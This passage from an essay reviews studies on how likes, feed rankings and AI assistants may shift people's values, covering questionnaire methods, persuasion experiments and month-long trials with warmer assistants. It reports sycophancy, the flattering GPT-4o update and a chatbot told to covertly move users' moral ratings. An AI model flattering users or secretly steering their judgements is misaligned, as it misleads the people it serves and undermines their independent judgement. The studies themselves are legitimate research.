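so a person who starts receiving likes four times as fast should wait half as long between posts.

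Lindström and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it fit the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect. When the estimated rate of likes was high, the time between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8% to 18% shorter on the forums.

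These records cannot rule out other causes, such as an exciting week that leads to both more posts and more likes. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted humorous images for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, with the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

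Frequent posting may have more to do with habit than with likes. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of when 2,696 Twitter users posted. The best models combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at the same pace regardless of the response, and people who posted more often showed more signs of habit. Someone who posts out of habit is not reasoning about likes, so heavy use of a service is poor evidence that its numbers have captured a person's values.

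Likes can also affect what people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a program to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual on one day, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage from that user the next day they tweeted. The analysis controlled for how much each user tweeted and for responses to other tweets. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter and for those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

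Brady and colleagues then ran two experiments with 120 people each. In the first, participants looked through twelve tweets from an invented network and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the experiment went on. Participants who had seen a mostly outraged feed were already more likely to choose outrage before they had received any likes.

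Neither study shows that likes became a value for anyone. Brady and colleagues gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows how people pursue that goal, not whether they adopt it on their own. They also measured how much outrage participants expressed, not how much they felt. A campaigner may learn that angry posts reach more people and write them to help the cause, which would be controlled use of a proxy. To find capture, researchers would have to ask people which of their posts they were proudest of and check whether the answers followed the like counts even when they had other reasons to prefer a different post.

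### Scores that users never see

Users can see likes, streaks and step counts, so the concept of value capture applies to them directly. A reward model's score and the ranking score of a post in a feed are hidden from users. People cannot adopt a number they don't know about, so these scores can affect their values only through the answers and posts they see.

An answer without a number could still meet Nguyen's conditions, because he writes only that the simplified version of a value is "typically" a number or something similar. For example, training might lead an assistant to judge every quarrel by whether the friend made the user feel supported. If a user reads this standard in answer after answer and starts applying it to all her friends without adapting it, it has captured her idea of friendship. To show that this happens, researchers would need to find the same standard in many answers,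 and then find users applying it to new cases without the assistant. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues found the assistant judging people in users' lives, but a judgement of one friend doesn't amount to a general standard for friendship.

Many possible effects of a hidden score would not count as capture. A flattering answer may convince a user that she was right without giving her a new way to judge friendships, and a feed may make her more interested in stories about broken friendships without changing her idea of a good friend. These effects may be just as harmful as capture, but hiding like counts would not prevent them.

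Unlike a step counter, an assistant can also adjust its next answer when the user tells it that feeling supported is not what she values most in this friendship. A conversation of this kind could help her tailor her values. But if she doesn't know that training has favoured comfort over candour, she has no reason to ask whether the advice is serving her friendship. A Fitbit wearer, by contrast, knows that the device counts only steps, so she can ask whether steps are serving her health.

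On a social feed, a hidden score can also change a visible one. Brady and colleagues point out that the ranking affects how many people see a post, and therefore how many likes it gets. Suppose the user's post about cutting off her friend gets likes from 6% of the people who see it, and her post about apologising gets likes from 20%. If the feed shows the first post to 5,000 people because it attracts replies, and the second to 500, the first gets 300 likes and the second gets 100. She may conclude that her readers preferred her cutting off the friend, although they were more than three times as likely to like the post about apologising. She could discover the mistake only if the service also showed her how many people had seen each post.

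The people who see the hidden scores work for the companies, and Nguyen's definition can apply to a company because it covers groups as well as individuals. His example is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report on its limitations, but governments largely ignored the report and competed to move up the ranking, even though no reward depended on it. A company that watches its approval ratings could similarly let them dominate its reasoning. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update may have been a step toward that, but one decision does not show that it had happened. OpenAI later promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, a kind of review that Nguyen would count as keeping a proxy under control.

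## Measuring values before and after a conversation

Two experiments from 2026 measured people's values or moral judgements before and after they talked to an assistant. In one, a shift had almost vanished by the next task, but in the other, researchers still detected a shift two weeks later. The results differ partly because the experiments asked people to rate different things.

### How the questionnaire works

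Asking people directly how much they value friendship assumes that they have put their values into words, and many have not. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz therefore wrote short descriptions of other people and asked respondents how similar those people were to them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her to have a good time" as an example for hedonism and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. The current version of the questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 of these descriptions, three for each of nineteen values. Respondents rate each one from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

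The instructions ask the respondent to compare the stranger with herself, rather than the other way around. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain that this keeps her attention on what the stranger cares about, which is all she knows about the stranger. Four of the six answers express at least a little similarity, because most people like to think that values matter to them, so the scale needs finer distinctions at that end.

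Schwartz arranges the nineteen values in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. A person can pursue excitement and pleasure in the same action, but excitement usually costs her some security. The values blend into one another like the colours on a colour wheel, so researchers can divide the circle as finely as they need. They often use four groups:

- Openness to change covers independent thought and action, excitement and usually pleasure.
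- Self-enhancement covers achievement, wealth and power over people.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity.
- Self-transcendence covers care and dependability towards people close to you, and concern for equality, tolerance and nature.

Openness to change and self-enhancement make up personal focus, and conservation and self-transcendence make up social focus. Three narrower values fall on the borders between these four groups: hedonism (pleasure) between openness to change and self-enhancement, humility between conservation and self-transcendence, and "face" (the wish to protect one's public image) between self-enhancement and conservation.

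Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The pooled answers reproduced the predicted order of all nineteen values around the circle, and scores for the four broad groups of values were consistent everywhere. But in about half the cultural groups, the data did not cleanly separate achievement, wealth and power over people.

### Why researchers centre the scores

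Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, because neither puts any value above another. Researchers usually remove such differences in how people use the scale by centring, which means subtracting each person's mean rating from their scores.

Suppose the user who quarrelled with her friend rates nineteen portraits, one per value, before and after discussing the quarrel with an assistant. The second time, she rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher and changes nothing else.

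| Group (number of portraits) | Rating before | Centred | Rating after | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change (4) | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Self-enhancement (3) | 3.0 | −1.00 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Conservation (5) | 4.0 | 0.00 | 4.0 | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence (5) | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.84 |
| Face and humility (2) | 3.0 | −1.00 | 3.0 | −1.16 |
| Mean of all 19 | 4.00 | | 4.16 | |

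Her centred score for self-transcendence falls from 1.00 to 0.84, although she gave those portraits the same ratings. Her concern for others now exceeds her other values by a smaller margin, but the lower score is not evidence that she cares less about others.

Centring can also hide a change. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016), Borg and Bardi argue that a person's mean rating may reflect how strongly values of any kind guide her life, as well as how she uses the scale. If months of using a feed left someone caring slightly less about every value, and all her ratings fell by the same amount, her centred scores would stay the same. Some researchers therefore run their tests on both raw and centred scores, as *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* does.

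### Assistants told to recommend nothing

Rahman and colleagues split the PVQ-RR into three sets of nineteen portraits to measure people's values three times without repeating a question. Their 200 participants read three dilemmas taken from Reddit posts. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where a partner was happy. Another came from an 18-year-old who wanted to be a personal trainer while his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third came from a 23-year-old who had arranged to move out but did most of the caring for a disabled sibling. Participants wrote at least 30 words of advice on each dilemma and then rated a set of portraits.

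Only the second dilemma involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text about the dilemma that the researchers had produced from the same three models' output and presented as coming from an AI assistant.

The main outcome was the difference between personal and social focus:

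(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

In the worked example, this score rises from −0.93 to −0.50. Centring does not change the score, because it subtracts the person's mean from both halves and the mean cancels out. The dispute over centring therefore does not affect the study's main result.

All four groups began on the social side. Right after the conversations, the score had risen 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). The ChatGPT figure equals the change in the worked example, where one person raised three ratings by one point each.

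Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Uncentred ratings of self-transcendence changed little, so participants did not report caring much less about others. Rahman and colleagues did not analyse the nineteen values separately, so it is unclear whether achievement, wealth or power over people increased most.

After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the other groups' differences from the control group had narrowed to between −0.06 and 0.08. Roughly a third of this narrowing happened because the control group's score kept rising, and the rest because the other groups' scores fell back towards where they had started.

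The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment compares talking with an AI to reading AI text, and it can't measure any effect the two share. The conversations took longer than the reading, with a median gap of 3.7 minutes between the groups at this stage. A live assistant could also raise new points, while the fixed text only restated points already in the dilemma. The extra time or the new points could have produced the shift without any special effect of conversation. A group that spent the same time thinking or writing alone would help to separate these causes.

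Rahman and colleagues suggest that values shifted in this direction because commercial models are known to lean towards the values of rich Western societies, which give more weight to personal interests. The shift was similar with all three assistants, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not run the obvious test of counting how often the assistants raised personal and social considerations. The dilemmas may also have contributed. Each came from someone whose own plans conflicted with another person's wishes, and discussing such a case at length may draw attention to what the writer wants.

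Participants' opinions of their assistant did not significantly predict how much their values shifted. A company that tracked only satisfaction would probably have missed the shift.

### A chatbot told to change people's ratings

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion. The researchers recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and analysed the 53 with complete data, whose average age was about 23. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a father requiring his son to become a pilot like him. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again.

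For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

The persuasive chatbot received the participant's first rating. If it was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, for example by asking about the pressure the person was under or whether the harm could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. It was instructed to use questions and comparisons and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

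| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot raised or lowered ratings as intended, and they were still shifted two weeks later. Views on punishment moved only slightly in the same direction, and by the second week the persuasive conversations had no detectable overall advantage in changing them.

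### Persuasion or drift

The chatbot's rule makes these results harder to interpret because, except when the first rating was exactly 5, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect known as regression to the mean. A rating of 8 reflects a settled opinion plus some chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading, and the chance part will probably be different when the person rates the act again.

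The comparison ratings alone cannot rule this out, because they averaged about 5.5 from the start. Suppose someone rates two acts 8 and 2, and two weeks later rates them 7 and 3 by chance. If she had discussed both with the persuasive chatbot, each change would look like a point of persuasion. If she had discussed neither, the changes would cancel out, leaving her average at 5 and making her opinions appear stable.

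Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting the comparison ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Just after the conversations, neither set of comparison ratings had moved significantly, while the persuaded ratings had moved in both directions. The difference between persuaded and comparison ratings was significant for the stricter direction (p = 0.008) and narrowly so for the lenient one (p = 0.045). This is good evidence that the immediate change was not just drift.

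The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks. Unpersuaded comparison ratings that had started high fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the comparison ratings narrowed the difference the chatbot had made. To measure what remained, they would need to compare the total change over the two weeks in persuaded and unpersuaded ratings that started equally high. The published check covers the two intervals separately and does not give that comparison.

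Drift probably showed up only at the later measurement because people can remember a number they gave five minutes ago but not one they gave two weeks ago.

Teng and colleagues also write that the effects grew stronger over time. The lenient ratings in the table fell by another 0.17 points between the second and third measurements, but the comparison ratings also fell by 0.17 points. Some persuasion may well have lasted, but these figures provide no evidence that it grew.

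A future experiment could avoid the difficulty by randomly choosing whether the chatbot pushes the rating of each act up or down, regardless of the first rating. The chatbot would then push some high ratings higher and some low ratings lower, so drift would be against the direction of its push as often as with it.

### Why the two results differ

| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
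| Instructions to the assistant | Help people think, recommend nothing | Move the rating in a set direction |
| What people rated | How similar they were to people with various values | How immoral particular acts were |
| Comparison condition | Reading AI text about the same dilemma | Talking to a chatbot about something unrelated |
| Direction of change | Towards personal focus with all three assistants | Stricter or more lenient, as instructed |
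| Last measurement | In the same session, after a new dilemma | Two weeks later, on the same acts |
| Change remaining | Almost none relative to the control group | Some, but drift may account for part of it |

The two studies asked different kinds of follow-up questions, so the difference in duration does not show that persuasion outlasts neutral conversation. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so a participant could recall a point the chatbot had made about that manager and reuse it. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma, where little of what the assistant had said would apply. People may keep applying an argument to the case it was about while their general priorities soon return to normal.

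Teng and colleagues describe their result as a change in moral values, but a rating of one manager's conduct is a judgement about a particular case. A participant might become more lenient because the chatbot convinced her that the manager was under pressure, even though she values fairness as much as before. The weak results for punishment fit such a narrow change, though Teng and colleagues note that people judge punishment partly by separate considerations.

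A change in someone's value priorities can outlast the task that caused it. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's reported values and mostly had small to medium effects. One 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others had an effect that researchers could still detect four weeks later. Those experiments openly targeted particular values. The assistants in Rahman and colleagues' study produced an immediate shift of similar size without naming any value. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make that shift last.

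### How the questions affect the answers

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Teng and colleagues' design is quite exposed to it. A participant who rates an act, hears arguments on one side for five minutes and then gets the same question again can easily see that a changed answer would interest the researchers. As precautions, the researchers excluded psychology students and had the experiment run by someone who could not understand Chinese, the language of the conversations.

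Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. That is weak evidence, since a person can notice that someone is arguing a case and still like them. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about would have been a more direct test.

Demand effects are less of a worry in the study by Rahman and colleagues. They told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and revealed their interest in values only afterwards. The assistants also took no side that participants could try to agree with. Participants may have guessed from the portraits that values mattered, but the control group saw the same portraits.

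A questionnaire can also change the values it measures, because being asked about values makes people think about them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the control group's personal focus rose across all three rounds, although nobody in it talked to an AI. Repeated questioning may be part of the reason, along with writing advice and reading the fixed text. A control group lets researchers subtract the effect of the questions if they influence everyone equally.

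But subtraction fails if answering the first questionnaire makes people more responsive to the conversation. Researchers can test for this with a Solomon four-group design, in which a random half of each group skips the first questionnaire. If the conversation has the same effect on both halves, the questionnaire did not make people more responsive. This matters for applying the results to ordinary users, who don't answer a values questionnaire before talking to an assistant.

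The same caution applies to any assistant that asks users about their values to serve them better. Rahman and colleagues point out that answers given just after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation. They suggest asking beforehand, outside the assistant, or again after a delay.

### Catching a change in how people apply their values

The portraits are poorly suited to detecting application capture, in which people keep naming their old values but judge particular cases by an outside measure. Schwartz deliberately left situations out of the portraits because he was measuring goals that apply across situations. Suppose the user spends a year on a social feed and starts to judge how dependable her friends are by how quickly they like her posts. If she says both before and after that year that someone who wants to be dependable towards those close to her is "very much like me", her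 score will be the same.

Schwartz notes that researchers can change the instructions to ask about a particular setting, such as work or family, where people's priorities may differ from their general ones. A version about friendship might show that the user seeks status more among her friends than elsewhere. It would still measure how much dependability matters to her, not what she counts as dependable.

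Judgements of concrete cases can show this, and existing studies already contain much of the material for a test. Rahman and colleagues collected 600 pieces of advice on dilemmas where participants could favour either the personal or the social side, but they did not score which side each piece favoured. Raters who did not know which group an adviser was in could score this, which would show whether the shift in portrait ratings carried over into advice. So far, the analysis shows only that people's advice echoed words and ideas from their own conversation. Both ratings and judgements of cases are needed because choices can shift while stated priorities do not, as in the restaurant experiments by Chang and colleagues.

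A direct test could use pairs of cases that differ in one detail. Participants might read about a woman who apologises to her friend and posts about it, then rate how well she treated the friend. The post gets 300 likes in one version and 30 in the other. The difference between the average ratings measures how much likes affect people's judgment of an act of friendship. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a different view of who was at fault cannot explain the result. The test would therefore distinguish application capture from the effect of a flattering assistant, which may just convince users that they were right.

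Researchers could run this test, together with the portraits, before and after a trial that randomly hides like counts from some users for a month or more. If the weight on likes grew only among users who could see the counts, and the portrait scores stayed the same, that would be evidence of application capture. If the portrait scores also changed, the users' priorities would have changed too. Each round should use new cases so that users can't repeat earlier answers or arguments they remember.

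Likes can also be legitimate evidence. If 300 people approved of an apology, it may have been a good one, and someone who considers that has not necessarily let the number replace her own judgement. The researchers could remove this reason for trusting the likes by telling participants that a computer had assigned the counts at random. Anyone who still rated the apology with 300 likes more highly would be responding to a number she had been told was meaningless. A one-off effect could be due to inattention, so an effect that grew over months of seeing the counts would be stronger evidence of capture.

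## Following what people like, want and choose over weeks

A user who rates an assistant's answer reports how one conversation felt. She might enjoy the twentieth conversation much less and still open the app every evening. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience liking and the drive to seek it again wanting. The two usually go together, but in gambling and drug addiction people can keep wanting something they like less and less. One rating can't separate them, since a user who enjoys a first conversation will usually want another. Researchers have to measure both several times in the same people and see whether they change together.

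### A month with a warmer or cooler assistant

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed what UK adults liked, wanted and chose over weeks of talking to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers could adjust by degrees how much the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They call this behaviour relationship-seeking, and it covers humour, displays of emotion, claims of human experience and signs of interest in a continuing bond.

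Kirk and colleagues controlled the assistant's warmth with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list added to them at a chosen layer. The researchers trained theirs on pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. Multiplying it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five versions of the assistant. Users can hardly change a steered model's style by asking. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models with only written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones changed by less than a quarter of a point.

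In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. The researchers randomised which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant could draw on their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session and, about a month later, answered a survey. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

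The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with warmer versions |
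| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, slightly faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the start and end only |

The first row reflects both novelty wearing off for the warm versions and people growing to like the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over the nineteen steps from the first session to the twentieth, the two trends together close about seven points of the gap, and slightly more than half of that comes from the rise in the cold versions' ratings.

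People found the assistant most engaging, and grew most attached to it, at a warmth setting of 0.5, and they liked it less at full strength. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of 0.28, and that newer models tended to be warmer than older ones. The model's sycophancy score on benchmark questions also rose with warmth, from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a wider range than the trials used. A user who described her quarrel to one of the warmer versions would probably have heard less about her own part in it. Some of what participants liked or missed may therefore have been agreement rather than warmth, and the trials can't separate the two.

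### Whether people wanted it more

The evidence that participants came to want the assistant more is weaker than the evidence that its appeal faded. The main measure was weekly agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about two points a week in every group, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the assistant for good. People can be sad that something is ending without wanting more of it. Every group faced the same ending, so the differences between groups are more informative, but they were small. Each full unit on the warmth setting added 0.6 points a week to the rise, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

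Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of wanting in people's behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the assistant. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% chose to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. On average, warm versions did not get clearly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

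Averages can hide people who moved in opposite directions, so the researchers fitted one trend to each person's liking and another to their sadness at stopping. Both rose for 45% of participants. For 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Warm versions produced one extra case of this pattern for roughly every 23 people, and warm versions combined with personal conversations produced one for every 11. These categories use only the direction of each trend, so a participant whose liking fell by one point while her sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone who had come to dread the end of the study.

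After a month, people who talked to warm versions had about the same emotional and social health as people who talked to cold ones. The researchers scored both using questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, and the difference in social health (0.04) was not detectable. The margins of error rule out all but very small average effects over this period, which suggests that people weren't coming back because the conversations improved their health. Warm versions did leave people in a slightly better mood right after talking, but that benefit also shrank over the weeks.

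The subject of the conversations mattered a little more. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-session trial, who had talked to the assistant only once, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. The gap may therefore have arisen because discussing policy for a month did people some good, rather than because discussing personal matters harmed them.

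### Why early ratings overstate approval

Developers usually collect preference data from single, brief interactions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such data overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run, because its 11-point advantage after the first conversation shrank to 4 points by the twentieth.

The warm versions were still ahead at the end, so early ratings were right about which versions did better but overstated their lead. The size of the lead matters if warmth makes answers worse in some other way. Suppose users would count that loss as equal to six points of engagement. The developer should accept the trade if she goes by first conversations, but refuse it if she goes by the twentieth. A reward model trained on first conversations would learn to accept it.

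This result may not carry over to ordinary RLHF, for two reasons. First, participants rated a single assistant on a scale and never saw another version, while the raters behind most reward models choose between two replies. After a month with a warm assistant, a person might rate it lower than she once did and still choose a warm reply over a cooler one. The trial could have tested this by offering returning participants a side-by-side choice. Second, the trial paid people to continue, and nearly all of them did. On a real service, users who tire of an assistant leave, so the ratings that arrive after a month come disproportionately from those who still like it. To correct for early enthusiasm, a company would also have to follow the people who left.

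Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed over the month. A first conversation seems to be a fair guide to whether people find an assistant useful, but a poor guide to how long they will enjoy talking to it.

### Choosing a confidant

Researchers can also measure people's choices repeatedly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, on whether people would turn to AI or to other people with personal issues. The 981 participants in the final sample used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whether, to talk about personal issues, they would choose a chatbot, a person online or a person face to face. They could choose more than one, so the percentages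 for AI and for a human add up to more than 100.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 to day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 to day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% to 31.9% | 82.1% to 76.5% |

The overall changes are small (d = 0.12 in each direction), and most people still chose a human at the end. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study has no comparison with people who used no AI, but the non-personal group serves much of the same purpose. Its members answered the same questions and used the same product for the same four weeks, and their answers barely changed. Familiarity with a chatbot therefore seems not to be enough to cause the shift. Surprisingly, the open group moved almost as far towards AI as the personal group, although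 only about 10% of its conversations were classed as emotional support, against 43% in the personal group. A small amount of personal talk may be enough to cause the shift, or something else in free conversation may have the same effect.

On the first day, the personal group was already 11 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI, so Shi and colleagues used a regression that controls for each person's initial choice. In effect, this compares people who gave the same answer at the start. With this control, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open group. Only the personal group had a clearly larger drop in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

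This adjustment accounts for the groups' different starting answers but doesn't explain why they differed. If the groups were of similar size, chance would produce an 11-point gap in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. Dropout is a plausible cause. The study enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981, and people who dislike confiding in a machine may have been quicker to abandon a daily task that required it. Those who remained in the personal group could then have been more open to AI in ways that a single tick-box doesn't capture. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because it would have drawn the groups together and they moved further apart.

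The researchers also searched the transcripts for assistant behaviour that correlated with participants later choosing AI. Participants were more likely to choose AI if the assistant had often validated their feelings, and less likely to choose a human if it had often expressed empathy. These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way, since a user who is warming to an assistant tells it more about her feelings and so gives it more to validate.

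### A changed value or a changed belief

Suppose the user with the quarrel would have called her sister in January but opens ChatGPT in February. She may have come to care less about what a sister offers, or she may care about the same things as before but have found the assistant better at them than she expected. A simple model shows why we can't tell which from her choice. She rates each confidant from 1 to 7 for emotional support and for not judging her, then chooses the one with the higher weighted average. At the start, she gives her sister 6 for support and 4 for not judging, and the assistant 4 and 6.

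| Situation | Sister | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Start: support counts for 60%, not being judged for 40% | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| She now rates the assistant's support at 5 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Her ratings stay the same, but support counts for 40% and not being judged for 60% | 4.8 | 5.2 |

Only a belief has changed in the second row, and only her priorities have changed in the third. She opens the app in both cases, and her answers to the questions in the 28-day study would be the same.

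Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues show that beliefs change by about as much as the second row assumes. Participants recalled an emotional experience, said what they expected from an AI and from a human stranger, and chose which they would prefer to talk to. Regardless of that choice, the researchers randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Everyone knew which they were talking to. Afterwards, people who had talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Among those who had wanted a human, one conversation raised their opinion of AI support to the level that people who preferred AI had started with.

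Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. Participants who talked to a human also changed their minds, because they found their partners much less judgemental than they had feared. But people who had asked for a human got less emotional support from the stranger than they had expected, and a friend might have given them more.

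Changed beliefs are therefore enough to explain the shift towards AI, though these studies don't rule out a change in values. Before the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked participants how important each quality was in choosing whom to talk to. Asking again after 28 days would distinguish the second row from the third. The intentions that Kirk and colleagues measured are ambiguous in the same way, because a month with a warm assistant also changed what people believed about AI. Their view of it moved 14 points on a 100-point scale, away from a tool and towards a friend, and they became somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious.

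A changed belief can still affect something the user values. A user may tell her sister about a quarrel partly to keep the two of them close. If she goes to the assistant instead because it is patient and available at two in the morning, she may value her sister as much as before but speak to her less. A record of whom she called would show that change, but the PVQ-RR portraits and a question about preferred confidants would not. Shi and colleagues measured only what people said they would do.

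The short experiments also give a reason to be cautious about user ratings in general. People who chose the AI and got it rated their conversations much higher than people who talked to a human rated theirs. People who wanted a human but got the AI felt no more empathy from it than others felt from human partners. Yet an automated judge rated the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it. A company that surveys its own users hears mainly from people who chose its product, and their approval is weaker evidence of how the same answers would strike someone who had nobody else to ask.

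### Feeds altered for days or months

Researchers have run longer and larger trials on social feeds than on assistants, mostly to see whether feeds make political opponents dislike each other more. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarisation and often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). These trials measured such feelings after people had used a changed feed for days or months, while the audit by Milli and colleagues measured them only immediately after people had read a few tweets.

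In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe a ten-day trial on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the US presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile attitudes, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down for some people and adding more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

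People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party in a survey the day after the trial, and people who saw more felt about two degrees colder. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference in these effects between the parties' supporters. Anger and sadness changed by roughly four to five points out of 100 in short surveys placed inside the feed, but the survey after the trial showed no difference in either.

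In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people for up to six months. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of outlets. The table compares this trial with the one by Piccardi and colleagues and with the experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on or off.

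| | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the changed feed | 7 days | About 7 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Feelings about the parties | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | No measurable change | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Other outcomes | Anger and sadness changed only while people were reading | Policy views moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction when the algorithm was switched on | No measurable change in wellbeing, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence |

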